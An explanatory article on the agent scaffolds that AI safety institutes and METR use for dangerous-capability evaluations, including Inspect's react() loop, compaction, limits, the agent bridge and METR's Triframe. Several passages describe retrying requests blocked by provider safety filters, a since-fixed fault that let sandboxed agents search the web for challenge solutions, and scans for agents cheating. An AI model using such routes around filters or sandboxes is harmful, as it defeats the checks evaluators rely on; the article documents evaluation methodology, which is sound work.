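# Standard agent scaffolds used by AI safety institutes and independent evaluators

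## What is an agent scaffold, and why do evaluators keep a standard one?

An agent scaffold is the software around an AI model that supplies prompts and tools, returns results to the model and decides when the model stops. A language model on its own takes in and produces text, but a scaffold lets it run commands, edit files and work through tasks with many steps. An agent is the model and the scaffold running together on a task.

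Government institutes and independent research groups test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Much of that testing needs a model that can act, so the testers need a scaffold. Several keep a general-purpose scaffold, called a reference agent, and run it with many different models.

Usage of "scaffold" and "harness" varies. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, use both words for the same layer of software. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the scaffolding as the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format, and the harness as the loop that calls the model and handles its tool calls. Evaluators mostly use "scaffold" to cover both.

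### From a bare model to an agent

In one task from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular dynamics simulation. The task takes a human about nine minutes. It comes with written instructions, starter resources (typically code, data and documentation) and a scoring function, a program that grades the result automatically.

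If an evaluator gives those instructions to a model without a scaffold, the model can explain how such simulations work and list the usual mistakes in their input files. But it cannot open these particular files or run the simulation to see the error, and it gets no feedback if its first guess is wrong. Any fix it proposes is only text in its reply, so the files on disk don't change and the score is zero.

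A scaffold lets a model act by running the tools it requests and returning the results. It first sends the model a prompt with the task instructions and usually some general advice on how to work and how to submit an answer. It also sends a list of tools, such as one that runs shell commands and one that runs Python. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format, for example to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation, and calls the model again with the whole conversation so far. The model might next open a file, change a value, run the simulation, read the new error and try something else. This loop needs little code. The example in *Agent Basics*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to building agents, has fewer than twenty lines, excluding comments.

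The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, so that a mistaken or destructive command cannot damage the evaluator's other systems.

The scaffold also manages the agent's memory. A model retains nothing between calls, so the agent's only record of its bug hunt is the conversation that the scaffold sends back each time. That conversation grows with every file listing and error message. On a long task it can outgrow the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Some scaffolds then shorten or summarise the earlier messages, which is called compaction.

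Last, something has to end the run. The agent may submit an answer, but it may also drift off task or repeat the same failing command for hours, so the UK AI Security Institute advises users always to set a limit on messages, tokens or time. A token is a word or part of one, and the token budget is the most text an agent may read and write in one attempt at a task. In a 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, allowed 500,000 or one million tokens, depending on the task set. The research nonprofit METR allowed 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-5, according to its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). CAISI weights its tokens, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to matter.

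The transcript is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results. If the agent fails the simulation task, the model may have misunderstood the file format, or a tool may have timed out before the simulation finished. The score is zero either way, so an evaluator has to read the transcript to find out which happened.

Evaluators can combine results from many tasks into a single figure, and the best known is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts each agent's probability of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that probability is 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about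 a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance on every task of about that length. The time horizon also measures how long people take, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The time horizon also has a ceiling. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR fits the time-horizon curve to the results of an agent, so the scaffold is part of what the number measures, even though people quote it as a fact about the model.

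### Framework, agent and task set

Inspect, which many evaluation reports mention, is a software framework for building and running evaluations, not an agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide describes an evaluation as a dataset of problems, a solver that produces an answer to each, and a scorer that grades the answers. The solver can be a single call to the model, which is enough for a quiz of factual questions, or it can be an agent. Inspect includes some agents, among them one that follows the ReAct loop, in which the model reasons, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. It can also run agents from elsewhere, such as Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their customers.

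The task set is separate again. Inspect's terminology does not help, because in Inspect a "task" is the dataset, solver and scorer together, whereas most people mean just the problem to solve. Two evaluators can share a framework and even a type of agent while testing quite different things:

| | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation | METR, time horizon measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Inspect | Inspect |
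| Scaffold | Inspect's built-in ReAct agent | Usually ReAct or Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold of METR's |
| Task set for agents | PortBench (moving command-line tools to another programming language), CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges), SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | HCAST and RE-Bench (software, machine learning and security tasks), plus shorter software tasks |

An evaluator can change one row without changing the others. In February 2026, for example, METR replaced its usual scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex but kept its tasks and its Inspect infrastructure. It had earlier changed the top row by moving from a framework called Vivaria to Inspect. So saying that someone tested a model "with Inspect" doesn't specify the agent, the problems or the budget, all of which can affect the score.

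### Who maintains the standard agents

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that evaluates the most capable AI models. It released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, which Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, helped found. In *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the institute reports that it uses Inspect for many of its evaluations and that other government institutions have adopted the software. Apollo Research, another evaluator, dropped its internal framework after a three-month trial of Inspect.

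The American counterpart, originally the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST, the federal standards agency that houses it. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The centre's official page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the DeepSeek evaluation and others from before the change carry the name CAISI.

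The centre is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. NIST lists among the centre's duties voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign systems and the state of international competition, so comparing models is a large part of its work. For example, its main finding on DeepSeek V4 Pro was that the model lagged the American frontier by about eight months.

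METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that says it studies the most advanced agents to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It runs on donations and does not accept funding from AI companies, although they give it model access and large amounts of free usage. The UK institute is one of its funders.

All three bodies run Inspect, and METR has built its evaluation platform on top of it and contributes code. Sharing a framework makes results easier to reproduce and saves each group from writing the same supporting code. But a subtle fault in Inspect could probably affect every group's results at once, which would make agreement between the evaluators weaker evidence than it looks.

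### Two uses that pull apart

Evaluators have reasons to use a standard scaffold rather than each developer's own agent, even though products like Claude Code and Codex have had far more engineering effort than a loop of twenty lines. One reason is that testing Claude in Claude Code against GPT-5 in Codex changes both the model and the scaffold, so a gap between the scores could come from either. Another is that the companies designed these products for a user who checks in on the work. In METR's runs, which had no such user, GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a short report and an offer of further help. METR also found no clear advantage for either product over METR's own default scaffolds, at least with the two models it tried, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

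Evaluators can use a reference agent to test different models in the same way, so that a difference between two scores reflects the models and not the testing method. The UK AI Security Institute recommends its basic agent as a sound basis for comparing models "both over time and across providers". For the same reason, CAISI held the scaffold and token budgets constant across its DeepSeek comparison.

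Evaluators also use the same agent as a starting point for elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, tools, scaffold and settings so that a particular model shows the capability they want to measure. The UK AI Security Institute suggests running the basic agent first, as a baseline for any custom agent, and says it can frequently match or beat custom scaffolds.

These uses conflict. To compare models, an evaluator runs them all on the same scaffold, but to get a model's best performance, the evaluator adjusts the scaffold to that model, and those adjustments may not help another. A gap between two models' scores may reflect unequal tuning if the evaluator tuned the scaffold separately for each model, or how well each model happens to suit the scaffold if the evaluator didn't tune it at all.

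In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using only one of the two scaffolds would have favoured one of the models. METR instead picks a scaffold for each new model using a small set of development tasks before the main test. It gives up some uniformity to get closer to each model's best performance.

CAISI instead used a fixed agent. It notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, likely because of differences in system prompt, scaffolding and token budget. Lower scores may be acceptable for estimating how far one country's models trail another's, because the gap matters more than the level. But this holds only if the shortfall is about the same for every model, which a fixed agent cannot guarantee.

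The government institutes have jointly acknowledged the problem. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says that grading should always be the same for every model, but that the strictness of the rules on prompts and settings should depend on what the evaluator wants to learn. The Network warns that a prompt that suits a model badly "tells you little about what that model could do if prompted appropriately". The advice formally excludes agent evaluations, but the Network considers that its practices apply to many of them, and the point about prompts seems to apply to scaffolds too.

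Evaluators sometimes want to learn whether a model is safe to release. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to using measurements of specific capabilities to decide what protections their models need. Under such a policy, a low score can justify lighter protections. The argument that the model is safe to release then rests on an inability claim, which is a claim that the model cannot do some dangerous thing.

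A plain scaffold is a bigger problem for claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability than for comparisons between models. If the scaffold lowers every model's score on a set of hacking challenges by ten percentage points, the ranking stays the same. But a claim of inability depends on the score itself, and those ten points could separate a model that falls short of a danger threshold from one that crosses it. A low score from an untuned agent may show only that this agent failed, and anyone who later gets access to the model could use a better scaffold and a bigger budget.

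## How does the standard agent in the UK institute's Inspect framework work?

Inspect's standard agent is react(), a function that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains and that CAISI ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro. An evaluator calls it with a prompt, some tools and a few optional settings. The function runs a model in a loop until the model submits an answer or something else stops the run. Apart from the tool for submitting, react() has no tools until the evaluator supplies them. Two evaluators can therefore both report using react() even if one gave the model only a shell and the other added a text editor and web search.

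The name comes from *ReAct*, a research paper about combining reasoning with actions. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the documentation page for the function, ReAct is the most common design in agent frameworks and "the baseline against which you should measure more complex agents". The institute adds, without giving measurements, that it can be surprisingly difficult to tune an agent by hand to beat ReAct on a diverse set of tasks. That claim is limited to diverse tasks, so an agent built for one kind of hacking challenge could still beat ReAct on that kind.

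### The prompt, the loop and the submit tool

Before the first model call, react() builds a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the task. The evaluator can write part of it, which might explain that the model is playing a hacking game on an Ubuntu machine. By default, react() adds text explaining that the model has tools and will see each result straight away, that it should reason before it acts, and that it should call submit() when it has an answer. If several agents hand work to each other, react() also adds text about handoffs. An evaluator who wants full control of the prompt has to switch off each default text separately.

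The general text guards against a model that starts running commands without a plan, or that finishes the work without knowing how to submit it. It probably raises some models' scores more than others', because a model already trained to reason before each action has less to gain from the reminder.

react() then starts a loop in which it calls the model, runs any tools the model requests and returns the results, including ordinary errors. The UK AI Security Institute explains in its older guide that Inspect by default reports errors such as a missing file or a timed-out command to the model, so the model can try something else. If these errors ended the run, one mistyped file name could make the model fail the whole task.

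Many simple agents, including the loop of under twenty lines in that older guide, stop as soon as a reply contains no tool call. But models sometimes announce that they are about to use a tool and then don't. If the loop stops there, the unfinished task gets a zero, which is weak evidence of the model's ability. In react(), the model has to call submit() to show that it has finished. If a reply contains no tool call, react() prompts the model to "proceed to the next step using your best judgement", or to call submit() if it believes it is done.

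This message also prompts a model to continue when it stops to report progress or offer further help, as GPT-5 often did in METR's runs with Codex, so it will usually raise the score. An evaluator can reword the message, or supply a function that decides at each step whether the run should continue. The evaluator can also switch off submit(), and the agent then ends at the first reply without a tool call, like the simple loops.

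Because the scaffold requires an explicit call to submit an answer, a model can solve a task and never submit. But the call also gives the scaffold a definite point at which to grade the answer, which makes repeated attempts possible. By default the model gets one attempt. If the evaluator allows more, react() runs the task's own scorer on each submission. A score of 1.0 ends the run. For any lower score, react() sends the model a message that the answer was incorrect, and the model continues in the same conversation.

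UK AISI defends repeated attempts as a good model of some real work, such as an engineer trying several fixes for a bug while tests report whether each one worked. On tasks graded only as right or wrong, an extra attempt can't lower the score, because the run would otherwise have ended in failure. But the score then measures whether the model can succeed with some help from the grader. This is reasonable when the answer is a long secret string, but much less so for a multiple-choice question, where the model could guess until it was right.

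### A capture-the-flag run, turn by turn

The documentation's main example is a capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the model must find a hidden string (the flag) that begins with "picoCTF". The agent has a shell and a text editor, and the evaluator allows three attempts. The run below is invented but follows the documented behaviour of react().

On the first turn, the model receives the system prompt and the task, writes that it will start by looking around, and calls the shell to list the files in its folder. The command runs in the sandbox, and its output adds two file names to the conversation, one for a text file of notes and one for a locked archive.

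On the second turn, the model opens the notes. They contain a string formatted like a flag and, further down, a remark about a pet's name.

On the third turn, the model replies that it has found the flag and will submit it, but the reply contains no tool call, so react() adds the standard reminder to continue or submit.

On the fourth turn, the model calls submit() with the string from the notes. react() passes the string to the scorer, which compares it with the true flag and returns a zero because the string was a decoy. The model has used one of its three attempts, and it next receives a message that the submission was incorrect.

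On the fifth turn the model goes back to the notes, which are still in the conversation, and tries the pet's name as the archive password. The archive opens, and the shell prints a second string.

On the sixth turn the model submits the second string. The scorer returns 1.0 and the run ends, with one attempt unused.

The final score is the same as if the model had submitted the right flag the first time, so only the transcript shows that it needed two tries. Under other settings, the same replies would have scored zero, with the run ending when the model was one step from the solution. The run would have ended on the third turn, with the decoy as its answer, if no explicit submit() call were required, and on the fourth turn under the default of one attempt.

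### Refusals, full context windows and limits

Hacking tasks often trigger the safety filters that AI companies place around their models. A request near the boundary of a filter may be blocked once and go through on the next try, so UK AISI offers a setting that repeats a blocked request up to a chosen number of times. The setting is off by default, but switching it on can raise scores on security tasks, where intermittent blocks can otherwise make a capable model look weak.

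The setting only covers replies that the provider marks as filtered. If a model refuses in ordinary text without calling a tool, react() sends its usual reminder. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) also records a flaw in the retries that lasted until August 2026. If an evaluator had switched on caching, which stores model replies for reuse, Inspect replayed the stored refusal instead of querying the model again.

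By default, a run ends when the conversation fills the model's context window, and the log records the reason. This puts models at a disadvantage if they have small context windows, write at length, or read large files, even when every model has the same settings.

Evaluators can avoid this in two ways. Truncation, which is off by default, drops part of the older conversation. Its automatic version cuts the total by roughly 30%, after which the model carries on without whatever was there. Compaction, also off by default, is more selective. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, it normally starts when the model's input reaches 90% of the context window. Inspect has several methods:

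- The edit method clears out old tool calls and their results, keeping for instance the last three.
- The summary method replaces the older conversation with a summary.
- The native method uses the model provider's own compaction service, where one exists.
- The automatic method tries the provider's service and falls back on a summary.

Any of these can raise a score by letting a long run continue, or lower it by dropping a detail the agent needs. If the summary in the example had left out the remark about the pet's name, the model might never have opened the archive. Evaluators can give the agent a memory tool, which UK AISI notes lets it save important details to files before compaction. Compaction changes only the model's input, and Inspect keeps the full history, so an evaluator can check afterwards whether a lost detail caused a failure.

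The automatic compaction method makes models harder to compare. It uses the provider's own compaction if the provider offers it, and a summary otherwise. Long runs can therefore work differently for two models even when the evaluator has chosen the same setting for both.

None of this stops a model that keeps working and never submits. react() has no setting for a message, token or time limit, so the evaluator has to set one on the task or around the agent. Inspect can limit messages, tokens, cost, total time, or working time, which excludes waits such as those after a provider rejects a request. When a run reaches its limit, Inspect stops it and grades the work done so far. Unfinished work can still pass if the scorer checks files in the sandbox, but a flag the model has found and not yet submitted will probably earn nothing.

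A tight message limit lowers scores by cutting off runs that would have succeeded. The invented run above takes about 15 messages for a very easy challenge, and the capture-the-flag example in the institute's older guide allows 30. A generous limit costs more but gives a model more time to recover from mistakes.

Truncation removes old messages, so the conversation may never grow long enough to reach a message limit. UK AISI suggests a time or token limit in that case. Since July 2026, evaluators have been able to set token limits that count only the tokens a model writes, or a weighted mix of several kinds, so a budget of "one million tokens" is incompletely described unless the report also states how tokens were counted.

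### How the agent has changed

Inspect's first general-purpose agent was basic_agent(). It existed by September 2024, when *Changelog* (2024), an earlier copy of Inspect's version history, listed a new caching option for it. It ran the same kind of loop as react(), with a submit tool, optional repeated attempts and a message urging the model to continue.

UK AISI introduced react() in April 2025, along with a new system for building and combining agents. An evaluator can run react() alone or under a supervising agent, and can replace more of its parts than with basic_agent(). If the evaluator set neither a message limit nor a token limit, basic_agent() applied a limit of 50 messages. The settings of react() include no such default, so an evaluator who switched without adding a limit could accidentally allow the model many more messages.

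Another difference is that, by default, basic_agent() replaced the model's final text with the submitted answer, while react() adds the answer to that text. With react(), a scorer that searches for the right flag anywhere in the output might therefore find it in the surrounding text, and an exact-match scorer might reject a correct answer because of the extra words.

An update later in April 2025 added truncation and a better reminder message, and the submit tool became optional in May. Inspect added retries after refusals in December 2025 and compaction in January 2026, followed by the native and automatic compaction methods in February.

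The main default settings have been stable. The UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* reference page still gives one attempt and no truncation, and the newer options are off unless the evaluator asks for them. But an evaluator who never touches a setting still gets a different agent from one version to the next, because UK AISI also changes the wording and the behaviour behind the defaults. Some of the changes that could affect a score are these:

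| Date | Change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A submit() call has to run without an error before the agent stops | A faulty submission no longer ends the run |
| December 2025 | The default prompts lose their line breaks | Probably small, but models read a different text |
| February 2026 | The agent stops if the model refuses three times without submitting | Fewer wasted tokens, but also fewer chances to recover |
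| May 2026 | The reasoning-effort setting starts to work on Claude 3.7 to 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, which had ignored it | Higher or lower scores, depending on the level chosen |
| May 2026 | Stronger prompts encourage models to make independent tool calls at the same time | More work done per turn |
| September 2026 | The text editor runs as the sandbox's default user, no longer always as the administrator | Some file edits may fail that used to succeed |
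| October 2026 | Compaction no longer starts too early on OpenAI's reasoning models | These models keep more of their history |

Several of these changes affect only some models, which is worse for a comparison than a change that shifts every score equally. For example, before the October fix, Inspect counted the earlier reasoning of OpenAI's models twice, so it shortened their conversations sooner than necessary.

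UK AISI's documentation for react() may lag behind the code. According to the changelog, the institute strengthened its agent prompts to encourage models to make several tool calls at once, but the default prompt on the documentation page does not mention this. An evaluator who wants to know what a model was told should check the transcript.

Between April 2025 and the end of October 2026, Inspect went from version 0.3.83 to version 0.3.287. Most releases didn't change the agent loop, but with so many of them, it is risky to compare a new model's score with one from a year earlier. The institute recommended basic_agent() for comparing models over time, but such comparisons work only if the evaluator keeps the Inspect version fixed or reruns the older models.

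In April 2026 UK AISI added deepagent(), a more elaborate agent built on react() that combines features made popular by Claude Code and Codex. It can keep a to-do list, store notes in memory and delegate work to subagents, each with its own instructions. One subagent gathers information and another plans. By default, both have tools that can only read files. A third has the full set of tools. A subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation and returns only a summary, so its intermediate steps don't fill the main agent's context window.

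Evaluators can test whether such additions help by running both agents on the same tasks, but they need to account for differences in the default settings. By default, deepagent() retries refusals three times and uses automatic compaction, while react() does neither. If deepagent() scores higher with these defaults, its subagents may not be the reason.

### Running outside agents on the same tasks

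Products such as Claude Code and Codex have their own loop, prompts and tools, and are built to call a model company's servers directly. To run one inside Inspect, an evaluator has to bring those calls under Inspect's control, which UK AISI's agent bridge does.

When an agent runs in the sandbox, the bridge starts a small proxy server there that accepts requests in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google formats. The evaluator points the agent at this server instead of the model provider's. When the agent requests a reply, the proxy passes the request out of the sandbox to Inspect, which calls the model under test and sends the reply back through the proxy. The bridge also tracks these messages so that Inspect has a record of the conversation, according to UK AISI's *Agent Bridge*. For Python agents that run outside the sandbox, a second version of the bridge does the same by redirecting the libraries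 they use to call a model.

Because the agent's model calls go through Inspect, evaluators can pair the agent with another company's model. They can then change the model and keep the scaffold, or the reverse, even when the scaffold is a commercial product.

Meridian Labs, which co-develops Inspect, has packaged the most popular alternatives to react() in *Inspect SWE* (the software package inspect_swe). To use Claude Code, for example, an evaluator replaces react() with claude_code() in the task. The problems, sandbox and scorer stay the same. If a task needs a tool that works outside the sandbox, such as a search of an internal database, Meridian Labs' *Claude Code* guide shows how to give the agent access to it.

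An agent run through the bridge differs slightly from the product that customers use. Since June 2026, the bridge has by default used the evaluation's settings instead of the agent's own for options such as reasoning effort and reply length. UK AISI does this because the agent may have set those values for a different model. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it may make a product perform worse than it normally does. Evaluators can restore the agent's own settings.

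Some agents also request more than one model, for example a cheaper one to write a session title. Unless the evaluator arranges otherwise, the sandbox bridge sends requests for a model name it doesn't recognize to the model under test, so these side jobs use up that model's token budget.

The bridge has had faults that could raise scores. Until August 2026, an agent in a sandbox with no internet connection could reach the web by having the model's provider run a search. Many capture-the-flag challenges have published solutions, so an agent could have looked one up. UK AISI now blocks such searches unless the evaluator allows them. That month it also fixed a fault that had kept message, token and cost limits from working properly on agents in the sandbox.

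The outside agent can also change when nothing else does, because inspect_swe downloads the latest stable version of Claude Code by default. In January 2026, Meridian Labs (2026) pinned Claude Code to version 2.1.3 to avoid a bug in compaction, then returned to the latest version in February. An evaluator who wants to repeat a result later has to pin the versions of Claude Code, Inspect and the model.

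## How do METR's agents work, and how have they been changed for newer models?

Most of METR's time horizon measurements come from three general-purpose agents. Modular is a simple loop that METR used before it adopted Inspect, and ReAct is the similar loop it uses now. Triframe is more elaborate because the model proposes several options before each action, rates them, and carries out only the best. METR built Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview after that model did very badly with METR's existing agent. METR now chooses an agent for each model it tests, which complicates comparisons across years.

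### Modular

In Modular, the model works mainly through Python and Bash, a command shell. On each turn it reasons in text and writes one command, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or the run reaches its usage limit, according to Kwa and colleagues. Modular also uses very simple context management to keep the conversation within the model's context window. METR calls Modular "very similar to ReAct".

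The name presumably refers to its separable parts. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on machine learning research code, uses an adapted copy with five modules:

- The prompter assembles the instructions and the history.
- The generator calls the model.
- The discriminator checks the output or picks among several candidates.
- The actor runs the tools.
- The toolkit defines which tools exist.

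In Modular, the model writes only one command per turn, so there are no alternatives to choose between. Most of the extra work in Triframe goes into choosing among candidate commands.

Ten of the twelve models in Kwa and colleagues' table of scaffolds ran on Modular, from davinci-002 (a version of GPT-3) to the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR published another agent, Flock, in the same period, but no model in the table ran on it. METR developed its agents on a separate set of tasks and added no instructions for particular tasks. For the 66 shortest tasks, which take a person 30 seconds or less, METR instead used a simple prompt.

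Some early models could barely use Modular. GPT-2's context window was too small for it, so METR recorded a zero on every longer task without running the model. davinci-002 wrote its tool calls in the wrong format even after a reminder. These problems probably made little difference to the results, because models this weak would have failed hour-long tasks in any scaffold. Scaffold problems could have made more of a difference for o1-preview.

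### How o1-preview did badly on the standard agent

o1-preview was an early version of o1, a family of models that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. OpenAI's *o1 system card* describes the models as producing a long chain of thought, trying different strategies and recognising their mistakes. All of that should help an agent. But on METR's existing agent, o1-preview scored well below GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. METR then spent four days working on the scaffold, and o1-preview drew level with the best public model METR had tested. METR reported both results in September 2024. The model was the same throughout.

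According to Kwa and colleagues, METR changed the scaffold because o1-preview and o1 seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback from the environment and "generally acting as an agent". Six months earlier, METR (2024) had warned in its guidance on testing agents that the setup may be at fault if a new model is noticeably worse than its predecessors at basic skills such as following instructions and using tools in the right format.

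This remains the clearest case of a reference agent working poorly with a new kind of model. Modular had worked acceptably with a series of chat models from two companies, and nothing in that record showed that it would fail with the next one. METR also had some luck, because the new model scored well below an older one, which was an obvious anomaly. If o1-preview had scored slightly above GPT-4o, the result would have looked like ordinary progress, and METR would have had less reason to spend four days on the scaffold.

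The episode doesn't establish how good o1-preview was. Four more days might have raised its score again. The older models might also have scored higher with the new scaffold, which would make o1-preview's matching the best of them less impressive.

METR says it originally developed Triframe for o1-preview, but Kwa and colleagues' table lists o1-preview's agent as "duet" and gives Triframe only for o1. The paper groups the two together and explains only Triframe, so duet was probably closely related to Triframe.

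### One step of Triframe

In each Triframe step, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors each propose an action, and several raters compare the proposals. All of them are the same model with different prompts. The actors work in parallel, as do the raters. Only the highest-rated action runs, and its output is added to the history for the next step.

In the version Kwa and colleagues used, the model writes one plan and then six possible commands. To diversify the ideas, three commands are based on the plan and three are not. Each command gets two scores between −2 and 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average.

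Suppose the agent is working on the molecular dynamics task from earlier, and the simulation has just crashed with an error that names one setting. The advisor suggests reading about that setting before changing anything. The six proposals and their scores might look like this (the example is invented):

| Proposed action | Based on the plan? | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the input file that contains the setting | Yes | 2, 1 | 1.5 |
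| Search the documentation for the setting | Yes | 1, 1 | 1 |
| List every file in the folder | Yes | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Compare the input file with a working example | No | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Change the setting to a guessed value | No | 0, −1 | −0.5 |
| Submit the files as they are | No | −2, −2 | −2 |

The scaffold runs the comparison with the working example and discards the other five commands. In ReAct, the model would have written one command and the scaffold would have run it, which would have ended the task if that command had been the submission.

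The step takes nine model calls, compared with one for ReAct, if each proposal is generated in its own call and each rater scores all six proposals in one call. The plan takes one call, the proposals six and the ratings two. The exact number depends on the implementation, and it would be nineteen if every score needed its own call.

Checking each action can help because errors compound over a long task. If an agent needs 20 good steps in a row and has a 10% chance of a fatal mistake on each, it finishes about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). If the raters catch enough bad proposals to cut the risk to 2%, it finishes about 67% of the time. Real agents can recover from many mistakes, so the benefit is usually smaller. It also depends on the raters recognising bad actions, and they are the same model that proposed them. Triframe should help most with a model that can identify sensible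 actions but doesn't reliably produce them, which seems true of o1-preview.

Triframe uses more tokens per step than ReAct, so it can allow far fewer actions on the same token budget. If the conversation is 20,000 tokens long and every call processes all of it, one ReAct step processes 20,000 tokens and one Triframe step about 180,000. METR's 16-million-token budget for GPT-5 would then cover about 800 steps with ReAct but only 89 with Triframe. The ratio is rough, since conversations grow during a run and some calls may process a shortened history.

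### From Vivaria to Inspect

METR built these agents on its own platform, Vivaria. METR's *Vivaria architecture* describes an agent as a program that ran inside the task's container and communicated with a central server to get model replies and submit its answer. METR advised anyone who wanted a new agent to copy and modify an existing one.

Vivaria suited the kind of repair that o1-preview needed. A researcher could return to an earlier point in a run, change the agent's settings and continue from there. Vivaria also had built-in support for agents that generate several possible actions and use a model to choose between them. In August 2024, a month before the o1-preview results, METR's *Comparison with Inspect* listed both features as missing from Inspect. Evaluators could write such an agent in Inspect, but had to build more of it themselves. Inspect had other advantages, including standard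 log files that evaluators could share with people outside their organisation.

METR later moved its own work to Inspect. According to a notice on its *Vivaria* page, METR recommends Inspect for new projects and is winding down development of new Vivaria features. It kept Triframe and replaced Modular with ReAct.

METR describes its ReAct agent only briefly and doesn't specify whether it is Inspect's built-in react() or METR's own version of the same loop. Details such as the prompt's wording and what happens when the model replies without using a tool are therefore unclear, and either could affect a score.

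For a full evaluation, METR launches six independent runs of each task, or about 1,000 runs per model. In theory these runs take about a day, but faults in the infrastructure or the tasks often force restarts, and the whole process, including checks for cheating, typically takes at least one to two weeks.

METR handles runs at this scale with Hawk, a platform that runs Inspect evaluations on cloud servers. A researcher lists the tasks, agents and models in one file, and Hawk runs every combination. According to METR's *Inspect Hawk* guide, each evaluation runs in its own isolated process with freshly installed software, and the agents act in sandboxes separate from that process. Hawk stores the results in a database and can scan the transcripts for signs of cheating. In its August 2024 comparison, METR considered turning Vivaria into a tool for coordinating many instances of Inspect, which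 is roughly what Hawk does.

METR released Hawk as open-source software in the spring of 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it is for use by others, "including at least one government unit", but doesn't name the unit. The release makes it easier for another group to rerun METR's evaluations, although many of the tasks are private. METR runs lightly modified copies of Inspect on its own servers, while the standard Hawk package installs the ordinary version, so anyone who wants METR's exact version has to install Hawk from source.

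### Choosing an agent for each model

METR picks a scaffold by testing options such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex on a small set of development tasks. At this stage it also fixes any "spurious failures", its term for failures that don't reflect the model's ability. It then runs the chosen agent on a larger, separate set of tasks and calculates the published time horizon from those runs. Keeping the two sets separate matters because one agent will sometimes beat another by luck. If METR ran both agents on the final tasks and reported the higher score, some of that luck would end up in the result.

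METR used Triframe for GPT-5 and ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, in line with the preliminary comparison described earlier. METR reported which agent did better with each model but gave no figures, so an outsider can't tell whether the wrong choice would have lowered the time horizon by a few per cent or by half. In its public account of the procedure, METR also doesn't specify how large a gap on the development tasks it needs to choose one agent over the other, or what it does when the agents perform about equally.

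METR's description of the agents doesn't readily explain the pattern. METR considers Triframe "mostly to be optimized around reasoning models in general" rather than OpenAI's models in particular. Claude Opus 4.5 can also reason at length before it acts, yet it seemed to do better with the plain loop. Perhaps it already chose its actions well enough that the extra proposals mostly wasted tokens, but this is a guess. Since it is hard to predict which agent will suit a new model, trying both is sensible.

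### A trend measured with different agents

People mostly quote time horizons as a trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, but the method of running the models changed during that period. The horizons of the earliest models, which failed every task longer than a minute, depend almost entirely on simple prompts. Most of the models from 2023 and 2024 ran on Modular, o1 ran on Triframe, and METR has since chosen between Triframe and ReAct.

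Kwa and colleagues describe the agent for o1-preview and o1 as "slightly different" from Modular, which understates a change from one call per step to about nine. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page, which republishes the figures, repeats that most models ran on Modular and that METR slightly modified the scaffold for those two. Kwa and colleagues also omit Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, from their table of scaffolds.

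If a better scaffold raised every model's time horizon by the same factor, the measured growth rate would stay the same, but if it helped only the newer models, the rate would be inflated. METR mostly reused its existing scaffolding for models it had already evaluated, so the older models in the 2025 paper were not run with Triframe. Some of the apparent improvement between GPT-4 and o1 may therefore come from better scaffolds.

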